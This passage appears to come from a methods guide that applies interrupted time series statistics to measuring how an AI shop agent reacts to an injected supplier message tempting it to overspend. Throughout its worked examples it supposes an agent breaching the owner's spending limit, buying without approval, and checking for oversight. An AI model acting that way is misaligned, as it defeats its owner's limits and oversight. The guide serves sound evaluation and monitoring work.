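A jump followed by a straight line is only one way an agent might respond to a temptation. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, describe a more flexible family based on the work of Box and Tiao. If $\eta_t$ is the effect on day $t$, then

$$\eta_t = \delta\, \eta_{t-1} + \omega I_t.$$

The variable $I_t$ equals 1 either on day 41 alone or on every day from 41 onward. The number $\omega$ is the size of the initial effect, and $\delta$ is the fraction of one day's effect that carries over to the next. Different choices of $I_t$, $\omega$ and $\delta$ give most of the shapes below.

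| Shape | Effect after day 40 | How it might arise in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | $\omega$ on day 41, then zero | The agent overspends once and the supplier closes the account that evening |
| Decay | $\omega\delta^{\,t-41}$ | The message gradually drops out of the agent's memory |
| Lasting step | $b_2$ every day | The agent adopts a looser reading of the owner's limit |
| Ramp | $b_3(t-40)$ | Each purchase that nobody objects to becomes a precedent for the next |
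| Gradual rise to a new level | $\omega(1-\delta^{\,t-40})/(1-\delta)$ | The agent moves its regular orders to the account one at a time |
| Delayed onset | Any of these, starting later | The agent doesn't need credit until its cash runs low |

With $\omega = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, a decaying effect is 1.5 on day 41, 0.58 on day 50 and 0.20 on day 60. It approaches zero without crossing it, which makes more sense for a fading temptation than a straight line that eventually turns negative. With $\omega = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.8$, a gradual rise starts at 0.3 and levels off at 1.5. An analyst can also combine a one-day term $\omega_1$ with a lasting term $\omega_2$, for a spike that settles at a new level of $\omega_2/(1-\delta)$. (Hamaker and Mulder's article has $1+\delta$ in the denominator, but setting $\eta_t = \eta_{t-1}$ gives $1-\delta$.)

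The extra flexibility makes estimation harder, because a single run usually contains little information about $\delta$. The analyst needs closely spaced measurements while the effect is still developing, and Hamaker and Mulder point out that a longer series does not help. Hourly counts of the shop's violations are too sparse, so an experimenter can estimate $\delta$ well only for more frequent behavior, such as looking at the approval log.

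One event can also produce different shapes in different outcomes. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* (Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson, 2021) describes an earlier study of negative media coverage of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The number of patients who stopped taking statins rose briefly, while the number of prescriptions dispensed fell and stayed lower. Similarly, the shop's agent might overspend once but check for oversight from then on. The experimenter therefore has to choose a shape for each outcome.

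### Choosing the shape before seeing the data

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the shape of the effect from what they know about the intervention, not from the outcome data. A researcher who tries several shapes and keeps the best-fitting one is more likely to find an effect by chance.

Suppose that in the shop example the message had no effect, the days are independent, and the analyst uses the usual 5 percent significance level. A test for a lasting step gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the analyst separately tries a one-day pulse, a lasting step and a ramp, and reports whichever is significant, the false alarm rate is about 13 percent. Even a single model with both a level change and a slope change has a false alarm rate of about 9 percent if the analyst counts either coefficient as a finding. Trying different starting days would raise these rates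 further.

Zhang and colleagues found that 139 of their 153 studies used both a level change and a slope change, but only 21 gave a reason for their choice of model. *Obesity-Related Discourse on Facebook and Instagram Throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic* fitted all seven combinations of pulse, step and ramp to the 29 days around each event it studied.

Schaffer and colleagues are more permissive than Lopez Bernal and colleagues. They prefer to set the shape in advance, but when several are plausible they let the analyst choose with an information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalizes extra terms. This is reasonable for describing a well-established effect but unsuitable for deciding whether a temptation had any effect, because an ordinary p-value for the chosen shape does not adjust for the shapes the analyst rejected.

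Removing terms that are not significant is a milder form of the same search. Wagner and colleagues described this as a frequent practice and applied it to the New Hampshire data, where the fall was so large that it made little difference. It would matter in the shop, where the slope change of −0.05 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the analyst would drop it and refit the model with only a level change. This gives a constant effect of 1.14 with a p-value of about 0.02, whereas the average effect in the full model is 0.975 with a p-value of about 0.05. The simpler model overstates the effect because it fits one slope to the whole run. The flat days after the message lower that slope from 0.050 to 0.044, which makes the counterfactual too low.

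Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini (2018) warn in *A Methodological Framework for Model Selection in Interrupted Time Series Studies*, however, that when a model keeps both terms, a small level change and a small slope change in the same direction can make each other non-significant. Suppose the message adds 0.7 violations immediately and another 0.05 each day. With the shop's 60 days of data, neither coefficient would be significant, because each is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. The average effect over the 20 days after the message would be 1.225, about 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the experimenter names this average as the main result in advance, there is only one test, and it does not depend on how the model divides the effect between a jump and a slope.

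The length of the baseline can also change the answer. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate this with outpatient visits in England before and after a health reform. Using all the data since 2007, they found no significant effect, but when they excluded data from before April 2010, visits clearly rose faster after the reform. They had an independent reason to prefer the shorter baseline, because classification errors had affected the earlier counts. Without such a reason, an analyst could have picked either answer.

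When little is known about the likely effect, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest using separate data or a preliminary study to choose the model. An experimenter who studies agents can easily do this by sending the same message to several other agents in short simulated runs before the real injection. These runs show whether the response tends to be immediate or delayed, and brief or lasting. The experimenter then writes down the outcome, the baseline period, the expected shape, the first day on which an effect could appear, and the period over which to average it.

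### Counts and yes-or-no outcomes

A straight line can predict a negative number of violations. The count model with an offset cannot, and the analyst can give it the same four terms:

$$\log E[C_t] = \log N_t + b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t-40) D_t,$$

where $C_t$ is the number of violations and $N_t$ the number of actions. The coefficients now describe ratios. On day $t$, the message multiplies the violation rate by

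$$\exp\left(b_2 + b_3(t-40)\right).$$

Suppose the violation rate starts at 2 per 100 actions and grows by about 1.5 percent a day ($b_1 = 0.015$), with $b_2 = 0.405$ and $b_3 = -0.015$. The message multiplies the rate by 1.5 at the injection, by 1.29 on day 50 and by 1.11 on day 60. On day 50 the rate is 5.46 violations per 100 actions instead of 4.23, an increase of about 1.2.

The logarithm also changes the counterfactual, because a straight line on the log scale is an exponential curve on the original scale. On day 60, the straight line projects a rate of 5.0 and the curve 4.9, but by day 120 they would project 8.0 and 12.1. Choosing the scale that suits the baseline therefore matters more when the follow-up period is longer.

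The basic count model, Poisson regression, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Real counts usually vary more, which makes the standard errors too small. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used the model to estimate that coronary admissions fell by 11 percent after the Sicilian smoking ban. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate ratio was 0.864 to 0.925, but it widened to 0.839 to 0.953 once they allowed for the extra variation. An agent's daily violation counts are likely to vary even more, because one bad plan can lead to several violations in a day.

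Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a particular spending decision had the required approval. Logistic regression models the probability $p_t$ of a violation through its odds:

$$\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t-40) D_t.$$

A logistic model keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. In this model, the message multiplies the odds of a violation by $\exp(b_2)$ at the injection. If the odds triple, a probability of 2 percent rises to 5.8 percent, nearly three times as high, but a probability of 20 percent rises to 43 percent, only about twice as high. Readers easily confuse odds with probabilities, so the analyst should convert the result to probabilities or, preferably, to the expected number of extra violations. If decisions on the same day tend to go wrong together, treating each as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

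### Forecasting from the baseline alone

An analyst can also fit a model to only the first 40 days, forecast the next 20 and subtract the forecast from the observed values. CausalPy's *Piecewise Interrupted Time Series (Segmented Regression)*, the documentation for a statistical package, presents this as an alternative to fitting the whole series. When a segmented regression includes both a level change and a slope change, ordinary least squares estimates the baseline line from the baseline days alone. A straight-line forecast from the shop's first 40 days therefore gives the same average effect as the segmented regression, 0.975.

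Forecasting is more useful when the response is irregular or when a line with independent noise describes the baseline poorly. *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting* (Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli, 2021) uses ARIMA models, which predict each value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors. The analyst can remove a trend by differencing, which means modeling the change from one day to the next. The forecast estimates the missing $Y_t(0)$, and the analyst can report the daily differences between the observed values and the forecast, their sum or their average. Because the model has no term for the response, this method can handle an effect that appears on day 44, vanishes and returns on day 55.

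Menchetti and colleagues compared this method with a conventional ARIMA regression on simulated data. Their method worked well for a constant step and did better than the regression for irregular effects. They also applied it to an Italian supermarket chain that permanently cut the prices of 707 store-brand products. Because the cuts reached every product category, the researchers found no unaffected products to use as a comparison. Sales of the store-brand cookies rose, with little evidence of harm to competing brands.

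The method can also include other variables that predict the outcome, as long as the intervention does not affect them. Because the intervention on store-brand products was a price cut, the researchers forecast sales with the price held at its level on the day before the cut. For the shop, customer complaints would be a poor predictor if careless spending leads to late deliveries and more complaints.

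Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, take a similar approach with a model that adds together separate components for trend, seasonal patterns and related series. The model's basic trend has a level $\mu_t$ and a slope $\lambda_t$ that both wander:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \lambda_t + u_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + v_t,$$

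where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are random shocks. The software draws thousands of possible continuations of the baseline, each consistent with the data and with the analyst's prior assumptions, and subtracts each one from the observed series. The spread of the differences gives the uncertainty of the effect. Because each draw is a complete path, the analyst can add up the daily effects along it and get a correct interval for the total. A total makes sense for violations per day but not for a balance such as the agent's debt to the supplier, for which Brodersen and colleagues would use a running average.

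### How the forecast interval widens

A forecast becomes less certain the further it reaches beyond the baseline. For ARIMA models, Menchetti and colleagues give the variance of the estimated effect $k$ days after the injection, if the true effect is zero, as

$$\sigma^2 \left(\psi_0^2 + \psi_1^2 + \dots + \psi_{k-1}^2\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a new daily shock and $\psi_i$ is the fraction of a shock that remains after $i$ days. If 40 percent of each day's disturbance carries over to the next, the fractions are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The interval stops widening within a few days, at about 9 percent more than its width on day 41. If shocks never fade, as in a random walk, every fraction is 1 and the width grows with the square root of $k$. By day 60 the interval is about 4.5 times as wide as on day 41.

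These formulas assume the fitted model is known exactly. This matters little when the baseline is long, as in Menchetti and colleagues' simulated series, which had about two and a half years of daily data before the intervention. The shop's baseline is only 40 days. If the daily noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1.0, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22 for the average effect. The correct value is 0.49, which includes the uncertainty from estimating the trend.

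The Bayesian method includes this uncertainty, but it lets the slope change over time, which can make the interval too wide to be useful. If the slope typically changes by 0.05 from one day to the next, that alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.84 to a forecast 10 days ahead and 2.5 to one 20 days ahead. Brodersen and colleagues note that this kind of trend often gives implausibly wide intervals over longer periods, and they offer an alternative in which the slope varies around a stable long-run value.

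Because the intervals widen over time, a longer analysis period can weaken the evidence. In one of Brodersen and colleagues' simulated examples, the intervention had a real effect, but after about five months the interval for its cumulative effect included zero. An experimenter who chooses the end of the period after seeing the results could choose one that supports the conclusion they want, so the period has to be fixed before the injection.

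### Which method to use

Segmented regression is usually a better choice than an ARIMA model for a run as short as the shop's. Schaffer and colleagues consider it most appropriate when the trend is linear or otherwise easy to model and the remaining errors are independent. ARIMA models need more data. Wagner and colleagues put the minimum at 50 time points, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that complex versions often require hundreds. Schaffer and colleagues add that ARIMA models are unsuitable for small counts, which rules them out for most measures of serious misconduct. They are more useful for a frequent behavior in a run of many months, especially one with weekly cycles or strong dependence between days.

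The Bayesian model is most useful when the analyst has related series that the message could not have affected, such as customer traffic at other shops. Brodersen and colleagues call such series critical to accurate forecasts because they reflect outside influences that the treated series shares. Even with two related series and six months of data after the intervention, their model missed a 1 percent effect in about 90 percent of simulations, though it usually detected a 25 percent effect. With only 40 days of data and no related series, the result would depend heavily on prior assumptions about how fast the trend can change.

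A forecast, even one from a straight line, needs no data from after the injection. The experimenter can fit the model on day 40, publish the predicted rates for the next 20 days, and only then send the message. Nobody can then adjust the counterfactual to make the effect look larger or smaller.

A published forecast can still be wrong, and different models of the same baseline can give very different effects. For the shop, a straight-line trend puts the message's average effect at 0.975. A random walk with no upward tendency projects the day-40 rate of 4.0 forward, which makes the effect 1.5. A model with a constant mean projects 3.025, which makes the effect the whole raw difference of 2.475. If the days are independent, the baseline's slope is more than three standard errors from zero, which is good evidence against the constant mean. But over 40 noisy days, a steady trend can look much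 the same as a random walk that happened to rise.

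## Drift and trend breaks that nobody planted

Different processes can make a baseline rise from about 2 violations per 100 actions to about 4 over 40 days, and they imply different rates for day 60. The table describes four, which can look alike in a short, noisy record.

| Baseline | How it might arise in the shop | Projection after day 40 | Uncertainty further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | The agent's memory gains shortcuts at a constant pace | The line continues | Grows with the uncertainty of the slope |
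| Settling toward a level | The agent adopts a looser routine for one supplier after another until few are left | The curve flattens | Stays limited once the level is known |
| Random walk | Each day's practice starts from the previous day's, with no pull in either direction | The latest level | Grows with the square root of the number of days |
| Stable stretches with sudden breaks | A summary of the agent's memory drops one of the owner's rules | The average since the last break | Small until another break occurs |

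Suppose the shop's rate is a random walk that moves up or down by about 0.3 a day. About a third of the time, a line fitted to 40 days will slope up or down by at least 0.05 a day, the drift in the shop example, even though the series has no tendency to rise or fall. Over the next 20 days, the average rate would typically differ from the day-40 level by 0.8, so an effect of 1.0 would hardly stand out.

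Any of these baselines can also have a cycle. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) gave one model a physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Its scores averaged 0.63 but varied with the hour and the weekday. Daily totals smooth out the hourly variation. So that each weekday counts equally, the experimenter can use whole weeks, for example 42 days before the message and 21 after it instead of 40 and 20.

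### When the baseline levels off

Suppose that the shop's rate follows $4 - 2 \times 0.95^t$ and the message has no effect. The rate starts near 2 and closes 5 percent of the remaining distance to 4 each day. A line fitted to days 1 to 40 rises by 0.04 a day and predicts 4.74 on day 60, when the true rate is 3.91. The estimated effect on day 60 is therefore a fall of about 0.8, although the true effect is zero. This false fall averages 0.52 over the 20 days after the message, so a message that added 0.5 violations per 100 actions would seem to have done nothing.

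The problem would not be visible in a plot of the baseline. Between days 1 and 40 the line stays within 0.3 of the curve, while the daily rates scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1.0. Even a significance test designed for exactly this curve would detect the bend only about 12 percent of the time. With an 80-day baseline, it would detect the bend about half the time.

*Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) lists a correctly specified counterfactual shape among the method's assumptions. Ordinary intervals assume that this shape is correct. The shop's intervals allowed for uncertainty in the baseline's slope, but not for a nonlinear baseline.

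Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, measures this missing uncertainty. It is the largest gap, at a given future date, between two curves that agree at every point of the baseline. Without some limit on how complicated the curves may be, the gap would be infinite. Cho sets the limit with a Gaussian process, a model that treats the unknown baseline as a random function. A formula called a kernel states how closely the values on two days $t$ and $s$ go together. With time and the outcome rescaled to a common range, Cho's kernel is

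$$k(t,s) = e^{-(t-s)^2/b} + e^{-4\sin^2(\pi|t-s|/p)/b} + ts.$$

The exponential of the squared distance makes neighboring days similar, and $b$ sets how quickly that similarity fades. The sine term repeats a pattern every $p$ days, and the product $ts$ lets a trend continue beyond the data. The model keeps every curve that fits both the kernel and the baseline, and the interval is wider where those curves are further apart.

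Cho compared the Gaussian process method with others on simulated monthly series, including one whose growth slowed and another that leveled off. The baselines ran from 12 to 120 months, and the forecasts covered a year. The Gaussian process intervals contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time at every baseline length, while the segmented regression intervals contained it much less often. Coverage for Menchetti and colleagues' ARIMA method was close to 95 percent when the method was given the length of the seasonal cycle, except with short baselines. Coverage for Brodersen and colleagues' Bayesian model varied erratically and fell below 95 percent at intermediate baseline lengths. On real data about handgun purchases, segmented regression found an "effect" in 58 to 67 percent of the months before the event under study.

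This protection widens the interval. With 40 noisy days, it could easily be too wide to detect an effect of 1.0. The width also depends on the kernel, and a kernel learned from the baseline can't predict a sudden break after it. Under Cho's approach, though, anyone who claims an effect has to state and defend the range of baseline curves they allowed. The shop could use a simpler version, publishing two forecasts before the injection, one from a line and one from a curve that levels off, and claiming an effect only if the data depart from both in the same direction.

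### Do agents settle?

Knowing how agents usually drift would help an analyst choose between those forecasts. Drift accelerates in Rath's simulation, where the stability index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. If real agents behaved this way, a straight line would err in the other direction by projecting too little change, and the analyst would attribute the rest of the change to the temptation.

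Experiments with real models have found one mechanism that could make drift accelerate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that a model that sees its own past mistakes in its context makes more of them. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve this, but showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when the model reasons before answering. The shape of an agent's drift may therefore depend on how its software manages memory and on its reasoning setting, so a result from one agent may not carry over to another.

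In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift usually settles. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for behavior consistent with the goal. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical. In one experiment, models played customers of a shop or an airline. In another, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as an academic tone, while new requests pushed them to break those rules.

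Divergence did not grow steadily in either setting. In the customer conversations, the researchers inserted reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7, and average divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent. These results are reasonable evidence against runaway drift within a short conversation.

The claim that divergence is pulled back toward an equilibrium rests on a regression of each turn's change on the current level:

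$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force and estimate the equilibrium as $-a/b$, the level at which the expected change is zero.

| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Share of variance explained | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
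| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

These estimates appear to come from the rewriting task, which had reminders at turns 3 and 6, because divergence in the customer conversations averaged only 5.8 to 6.9.

Independent noise would produce much the same regression, even without a force that acts from one turn to the next. Suppose $D_t$ is drawn independently each turn around a fixed average. After a value 3 points above average, the next value is still expected to be average, so the expected change is −3. The slope is therefore exactly −1, and the regression explains half the variance. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, and two of the regressions explain 49 percent of the variance.

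Short series also tend to make the slope $b$ too negative. The slope equals the correlation between neighboring turns minus 1, and *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* found that every method it tested underestimated this correlation in short series, often giving a negative value when there were fewer than 24 points. Each of Dongre and colleagues' regressions seems to use seven changes. Over so few turns, even a random walk, which has no level to return to, will usually give a negative slope.

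The fall in the smaller Llama's equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 is weaker evidence still. With a slope of −2.44, a value 1 point above the supposed equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 points below it, then one 2.1 points above it, and the swings keep growing. The series has no stable equilibrium, so the model would not settle at 17.6. The larger Llama's estimate rose under reminders.

The same regression would mislead an analyst of the shop. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 and the rate follows the settling curve, the slope is about −0.83, which suggests that most of any deviation disappears within a day, although the underlying curve closes only 5 percent of its gap each day. If the rate instead climbs by 0.05 a day without settling, the slope is still about −0.76, and the formula gives an "equilibrium" of about 3.1, a level that the series passes on its way up. Day-to-day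 changes mostly reflect noise, so the analyst has to compare weekly averages to find out whether the drift has settled.

### Sudden breaks

When a baseline consists of stable stretches, the direction of the error depends on when the break occurs. Suppose the shop's rate jumps once from 2.0 to 3.0 and stays there, and the message has no effect. If the jump comes after day 20, a line fitted to the baseline slopes upward as if the rate were rising steadily, and it projects an average of 3.63 for the last 20 days. The estimated effect is then a fall of 0.63. If the jump comes after day 37, the line rises only slightly and projects 2.39, so the estimated effect is a rise of 0.61.

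Change-point detection is a family of methods that search a series for such breaks. A typical algorithm chooses the number of breaks $K$ and their dates to minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} C_j + \beta K.$$

$C_j$ measures how much the values within stretch $j$ differ from one another, for example by their squared distances from the stretch's average. Adding a break never raises the sum of the $C_j$, so the penalty $\beta$ makes the algorithm add one only when the sum falls by enough.

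With a daily standard deviation of 1.0, modeling the jump after day 20 improves the fit by about 10. This exceeds a common penalty of 7.4 (twice the logarithm of the number of days), so the algorithm would probably find the break. Modeling the jump after day 37 improves the fit by only 2.8, so the algorithm would usually miss it. Analysts are also most likely to mistake a break for an effect when it falls just before the injection, as this one does.

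The search can also produce false breaks. If a series climbs steadily by 0.05 a day for 40 days, the averages of its first and last 20 days differ by 1.0, the same as in a series that jumps by 1.0 in the middle. An algorithm that looks only for changes in level would report a break in the steady climb. Serial dependence has a similar effect, because a few high values in a row can look like a new level.

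*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) shows how often breaks occur in a real record. Kopteva sampled up to 750 posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, about every six hours in April and May 2026. Most analyses use around 210 of these samples. One series tracks homogeneity, the average similarity in meaning among the posts in a sample. Another tracks movement, the distance between a sample's average meaning and that of the previous sample.

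After removing a straight-line trend, Kopteva's algorithm found 12 candidate breaks in homogeneity and 5 in movement. Dividing the algorithm's penalty by √3 raised these counts to 22 and 17, and multiplying it by √3 lowered them to 5 and 3. The algorithm also accepted stretches as short as three samples, less than a day, so serial dependence could account for some of the breaks. Kopteva treats them as places to look for a real transition, which would need support from another measurement. Three periods have some of that support, since both series still have a break around April 8 to 10, May 7 to 8 and May 26 at the highest penalty.

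These counts give a rough estimate of how likely an injection is to land near a break by chance. If each break covers one day on either side, 12 breaks cover at most 24 of the 61 days in the two months, so an arbitrary date has up to a 39 percent chance of falling within a day of one. For the 5 breaks in movement, the chance is up to 16 percent. Across the range of penalties, the upper limits run from 16 to 72 percent for homogeneity and from 10 to 56 percent for movement. A visible change at the injection date is therefore weak evidence unless it is larger than the breaks that occur at other times.

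Moltbook's series describe a changing population, and a single agent may behave differently. Averaging hundreds of posts smooths out the quirks of individual agents, but one lost instruction can change everything a single agent does. The population's averages can also shift because different agents are posting. The experimenter therefore needs to use long runs of the same kind of agent, without the temptation, to estimate how often breaks occur.

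A control chart can look for breaks during the run. It compares each new value with limits based on earlier ones and raises an alarm when a value falls outside them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed models. Xie also notes that a model's interactions depend on what came before, so limits that assume independent values can be wrong. In the shop, such limits would be too narrow and raise too many false alarms.

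*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between control limits set once from an initial period and limits updated with a moving window. A moving window adjusts the limits to natural drift, but it would also adjust them to the effect of a temptation. With a window of 10 days, the shop's limits from day 51 onward would come entirely from days after the message. The experimenter should therefore use limits fixed before the injection.

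If an alarm goes off during the baseline, the experimenter can postpone the injection until the series has been stable for a while. If the break has a known outside cause, the analyst may be able to model it directly. The analyst should still estimate normal variation from the whole record, because a stretch chosen for being stable makes the agent look steadier than it is.

### How much information the baseline contains

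Even when the fitted trend has the right shape and the series has no breaks, neighboring measurements may repeat much of the same information. An agent that reads its own recent notes carries earlier mistakes into later work. Overlapping samples also repeat information. On Moltbook, for example, a post could stay in Kopteva's sample for up to a day while moving from one age group to another.

Kopteva estimated how quickly this resemblance fades. The decay time $\tau$ is the time the correlation takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. Across three series and two estimation methods, it ranged from 4.5 to 17.1 hours. The simpler method, which uses only the correlation between neighboring samples, gave 10.8 hours for homogeneity, with a 95 percent interval from 6.7 to 13.5.

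If measurements are $\Delta$ hours apart and the correlation decays exponentially, the correlation between neighbors is

$$\rho = e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

With $\Delta = 6$ and $\tau = 10.8$, this is 0.57. For estimating an average, $n$ such measurements carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones, a number known as the effective sample size. One hundred samples are then worth about 27. The interval for the decay time puts the number between 22 and 42. A standard error that treats all 100 as independent is only about half as large as it should be.

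Measuring more often would not help much. One hundred samples at six-hour intervals cover 25 days. Hourly sampling over the same 25 days would produce 600 measurements with a correlation of 0.91 between neighbors, and their effective sample size would be about 28. To learn more about the agent's average behavior, the experimenter has to extend the run. (Frequent sampling is still useful if much of the variation comes from the measurement itself, such as a noisy judge.)

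An uncorrected trend can look like very strong serial dependence. When Kopteva fitted the decay to the homogeneity series without removing its downward trend, she got a decay time of 60.9 hours, which would give 100 samples an effective sample size of 5. She rejected that fit because it described the data worse than a constant would. But if the series is really a slow random walk, subtracting a fitted trend also removes some of the wandering, so the remaining values look more independent than they are.

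Some analysts deal with serial dependence by keeping only every fourth or tenth observation. Kopteva did this when testing whether the distances between newer and older posts fell into some orders more often than others. The p-value was 0.0056 with all 106 samples from May and 0.085 with every fourth sample, 27 in all.

The loss of data is enough to explain the higher p-value, whether or not serial dependence had exaggerated the original result. The test statistic was 16.5 for the full sample. If the pattern were equally strong and the observations independent, cutting the data to a quarter would lower the statistic to about 8 on average, and it fell to 9.7. The thinned test therefore leaves open whether the pattern was real. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by keeping every observation and including the dependence in the model.

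### Correcting the standard errors

The usual model for serial dependence assumes that part of each day's error carries over to the next:

$$e_t = \rho e_{t-1} + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is new, independent noise. Ordinary least squares ignores $\rho$. Its estimates of the level and slope changes are still right on average, but its standard errors are too small when $\rho$ is positive. Several methods try to correct this.

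- Newey-West keeps the fitted lines from ordinary least squares and recalculates the standard errors from the correlations among the residuals, the differences between the data and the lines.
- Prais-Winsten estimates $\rho$ from the residuals, replaces each $Y_t$ with $Y_t - \rho Y_{t-1}$, does the same to the time variables and fits the regression again. The subtraction removes the carried-over part of the error. The first observation has no predecessor, so the method rescales it instead.
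- ARIMA estimates the lines and the error process together by maximum likelihood, and can use a more complicated error process than the one above.
- Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, allows for the fact that fitting the lines has used up some of the data. This reduces the bias in the estimate of $\rho$. Analysts can add the Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the interval to reflect uncertainty about the standard error.

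The choice of statistical method can decide whether a result is significant. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, reanalyzed 190 published series. Depending on which two methods were compared, the significance of the level change differed in 3 to 21 percent of the series, and that of the slope change in 6 to 25 percent. The median estimate of the autocorrelation $\rho$ was 0.20 with REML but about 0.05 with Prais-Winsten or ARIMA, and the gap nearly vanished in series of at least 100 points.

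*Evaluation of statistical methods*, a simulation study by the same group, includes an example that tracks hospital infections for 10 months before and 24 months after a switch to cleaning rooms with bleach. All the methods estimated a similar immediate fall in infections, but its p-value ranged from 0.002 with Newey-West to 0.095 with REML and the Satterthwaite adjustment.

The researchers simulated 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of length (6 to 100 points), serial dependence and effect. Most of the 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time. With ordinary least squares, coverage fell further as series got longer whenever there was serial dependence. REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment was the only correction that reached 95 percent coverage, in series of more than about 30 points, and its intervals were sometimes too wide.

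For series of about 12 points or fewer, the study recommends ordinary least squares because none of the corrections works well. The estimate of $\rho$ is so far off that correcting for it can do more harm than ignoring it, and REML often fails to produce an estimate. The study recommends REML for longer series and sets 24 points as the minimum for a design.

Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023, *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*) prefer the simpler method. Their simulated errors followed a more complicated pattern, in which a disturbance's influence lasted three periods. The table shows how often the 95 percent intervals contained the true value.

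| Method | Series of 20 or 50 points | All series, up to 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 84% | 81% |
| Newey-West | 74% | 83% |
| ARIMA-type model chosen by software | 81% | 88% |
| The model that generated the errors | 65% | 83% |
| Prais-Winsten | 88% | 92% |

The model used to generate the errors did worst when fitted to short series. It has three dependence parameters, so its estimates are unstable and its standard errors come out too small. Prais-Winsten assumes the wrong pattern of dependence but has only one such parameter to estimate. A correction related to REML largely restored the more complicated model's coverage but reduced its statistical power. With 50 points and no serial dependence, the corrected model had a 33 percent chance of detecting the effect, compared with 42 percent for ordinary least squares.

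For the shop's 60 daily rates, REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment and a single dependence parameter is the safer main analysis, and Prais-Winsten is a useful check. Both recommendations come from simulations that placed the intervention in the middle of the series, but the shop's message arrives two-thirds of the way through. The experimenter can test the chosen method on simulated series with the shop's layout, and should add this test to the plan written before the injection.

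Many analysts first test for serial dependence and correct for it only if the test is significant. The usual test, Durbin-Watson, is too weak for this. It detected a true correlation of 0.2 in 7 percent of 48-point series, and a correlation of 0.8 in only 26 percent of 24-point series. It also detected no dependence in the bleach data, where the REML estimate of the correlation was 0.23.

None of these corrections can fix a baseline that has the wrong shape. If the shop's rate is settling and the analyst fits a line, the estimated effect is centered on −0.52, whichever standard error the analyst uses. With daily noise of 1.0, the standard error is about 0.49, so the false effect will usually not be significant. If a better measure reduced the noise to 0.3, the standard error would fall to about 0.15, and the analyst would usually report a false improvement as significant.

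## Events that coincide with the injection

A coincident event is something other than the temptation that happens near the injection and could change the agent's behavior. Suppose the analyst's forecast for the shop is right, and the violation rate still jumps by 1.5 on day 41. If the company that serves the model replaced it with a new version that night, the new version may have caused the whole jump, rather than the supplier's message. Campbell and Stanley called this problem "history." Better standard errors do not solve it, because a regression estimates how much behavior changed on a date, regardless of the cause.

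The table lists the main kinds of coincident event in a long run. (The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.)

| Event | Trace in the log | How it could pass for an effect of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | A new version name, or nothing if the provider keeps the old name | The new model reads the owner's limit more loosely |
| Harness update | A new software version, system prompt or tool description | A warning before large payments disappears |
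| Context compaction | A summary replaces earlier messages and the token count drops | The summary omits the spending limit |
| Memory rewrite | A changed note, often in the agent's own words | The agent records a one-time exception as a standing rule |
| Tool outage | Error codes, repeated calls, missing replies | The approval system is down, so the agent buys without approval |
| Operator message | A new instruction from the owner | The owner asks the agent never to run out of stock |
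| News | A search result or customer message about a shortage | The agent orders early and in bulk |
| Task phase | A different mix of actions | The holiday season requires more large purchases |

Some of these events produce no error message. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that a system can drop, compress or misroute information while every component reports success. They propose ways to measure how strongly each prompt shapes the reply and the next prompt, but have not yet tested whether these measures detect known faults. For now, the experimenter needs to save the full text the agent received at each step, as well as the status codes.

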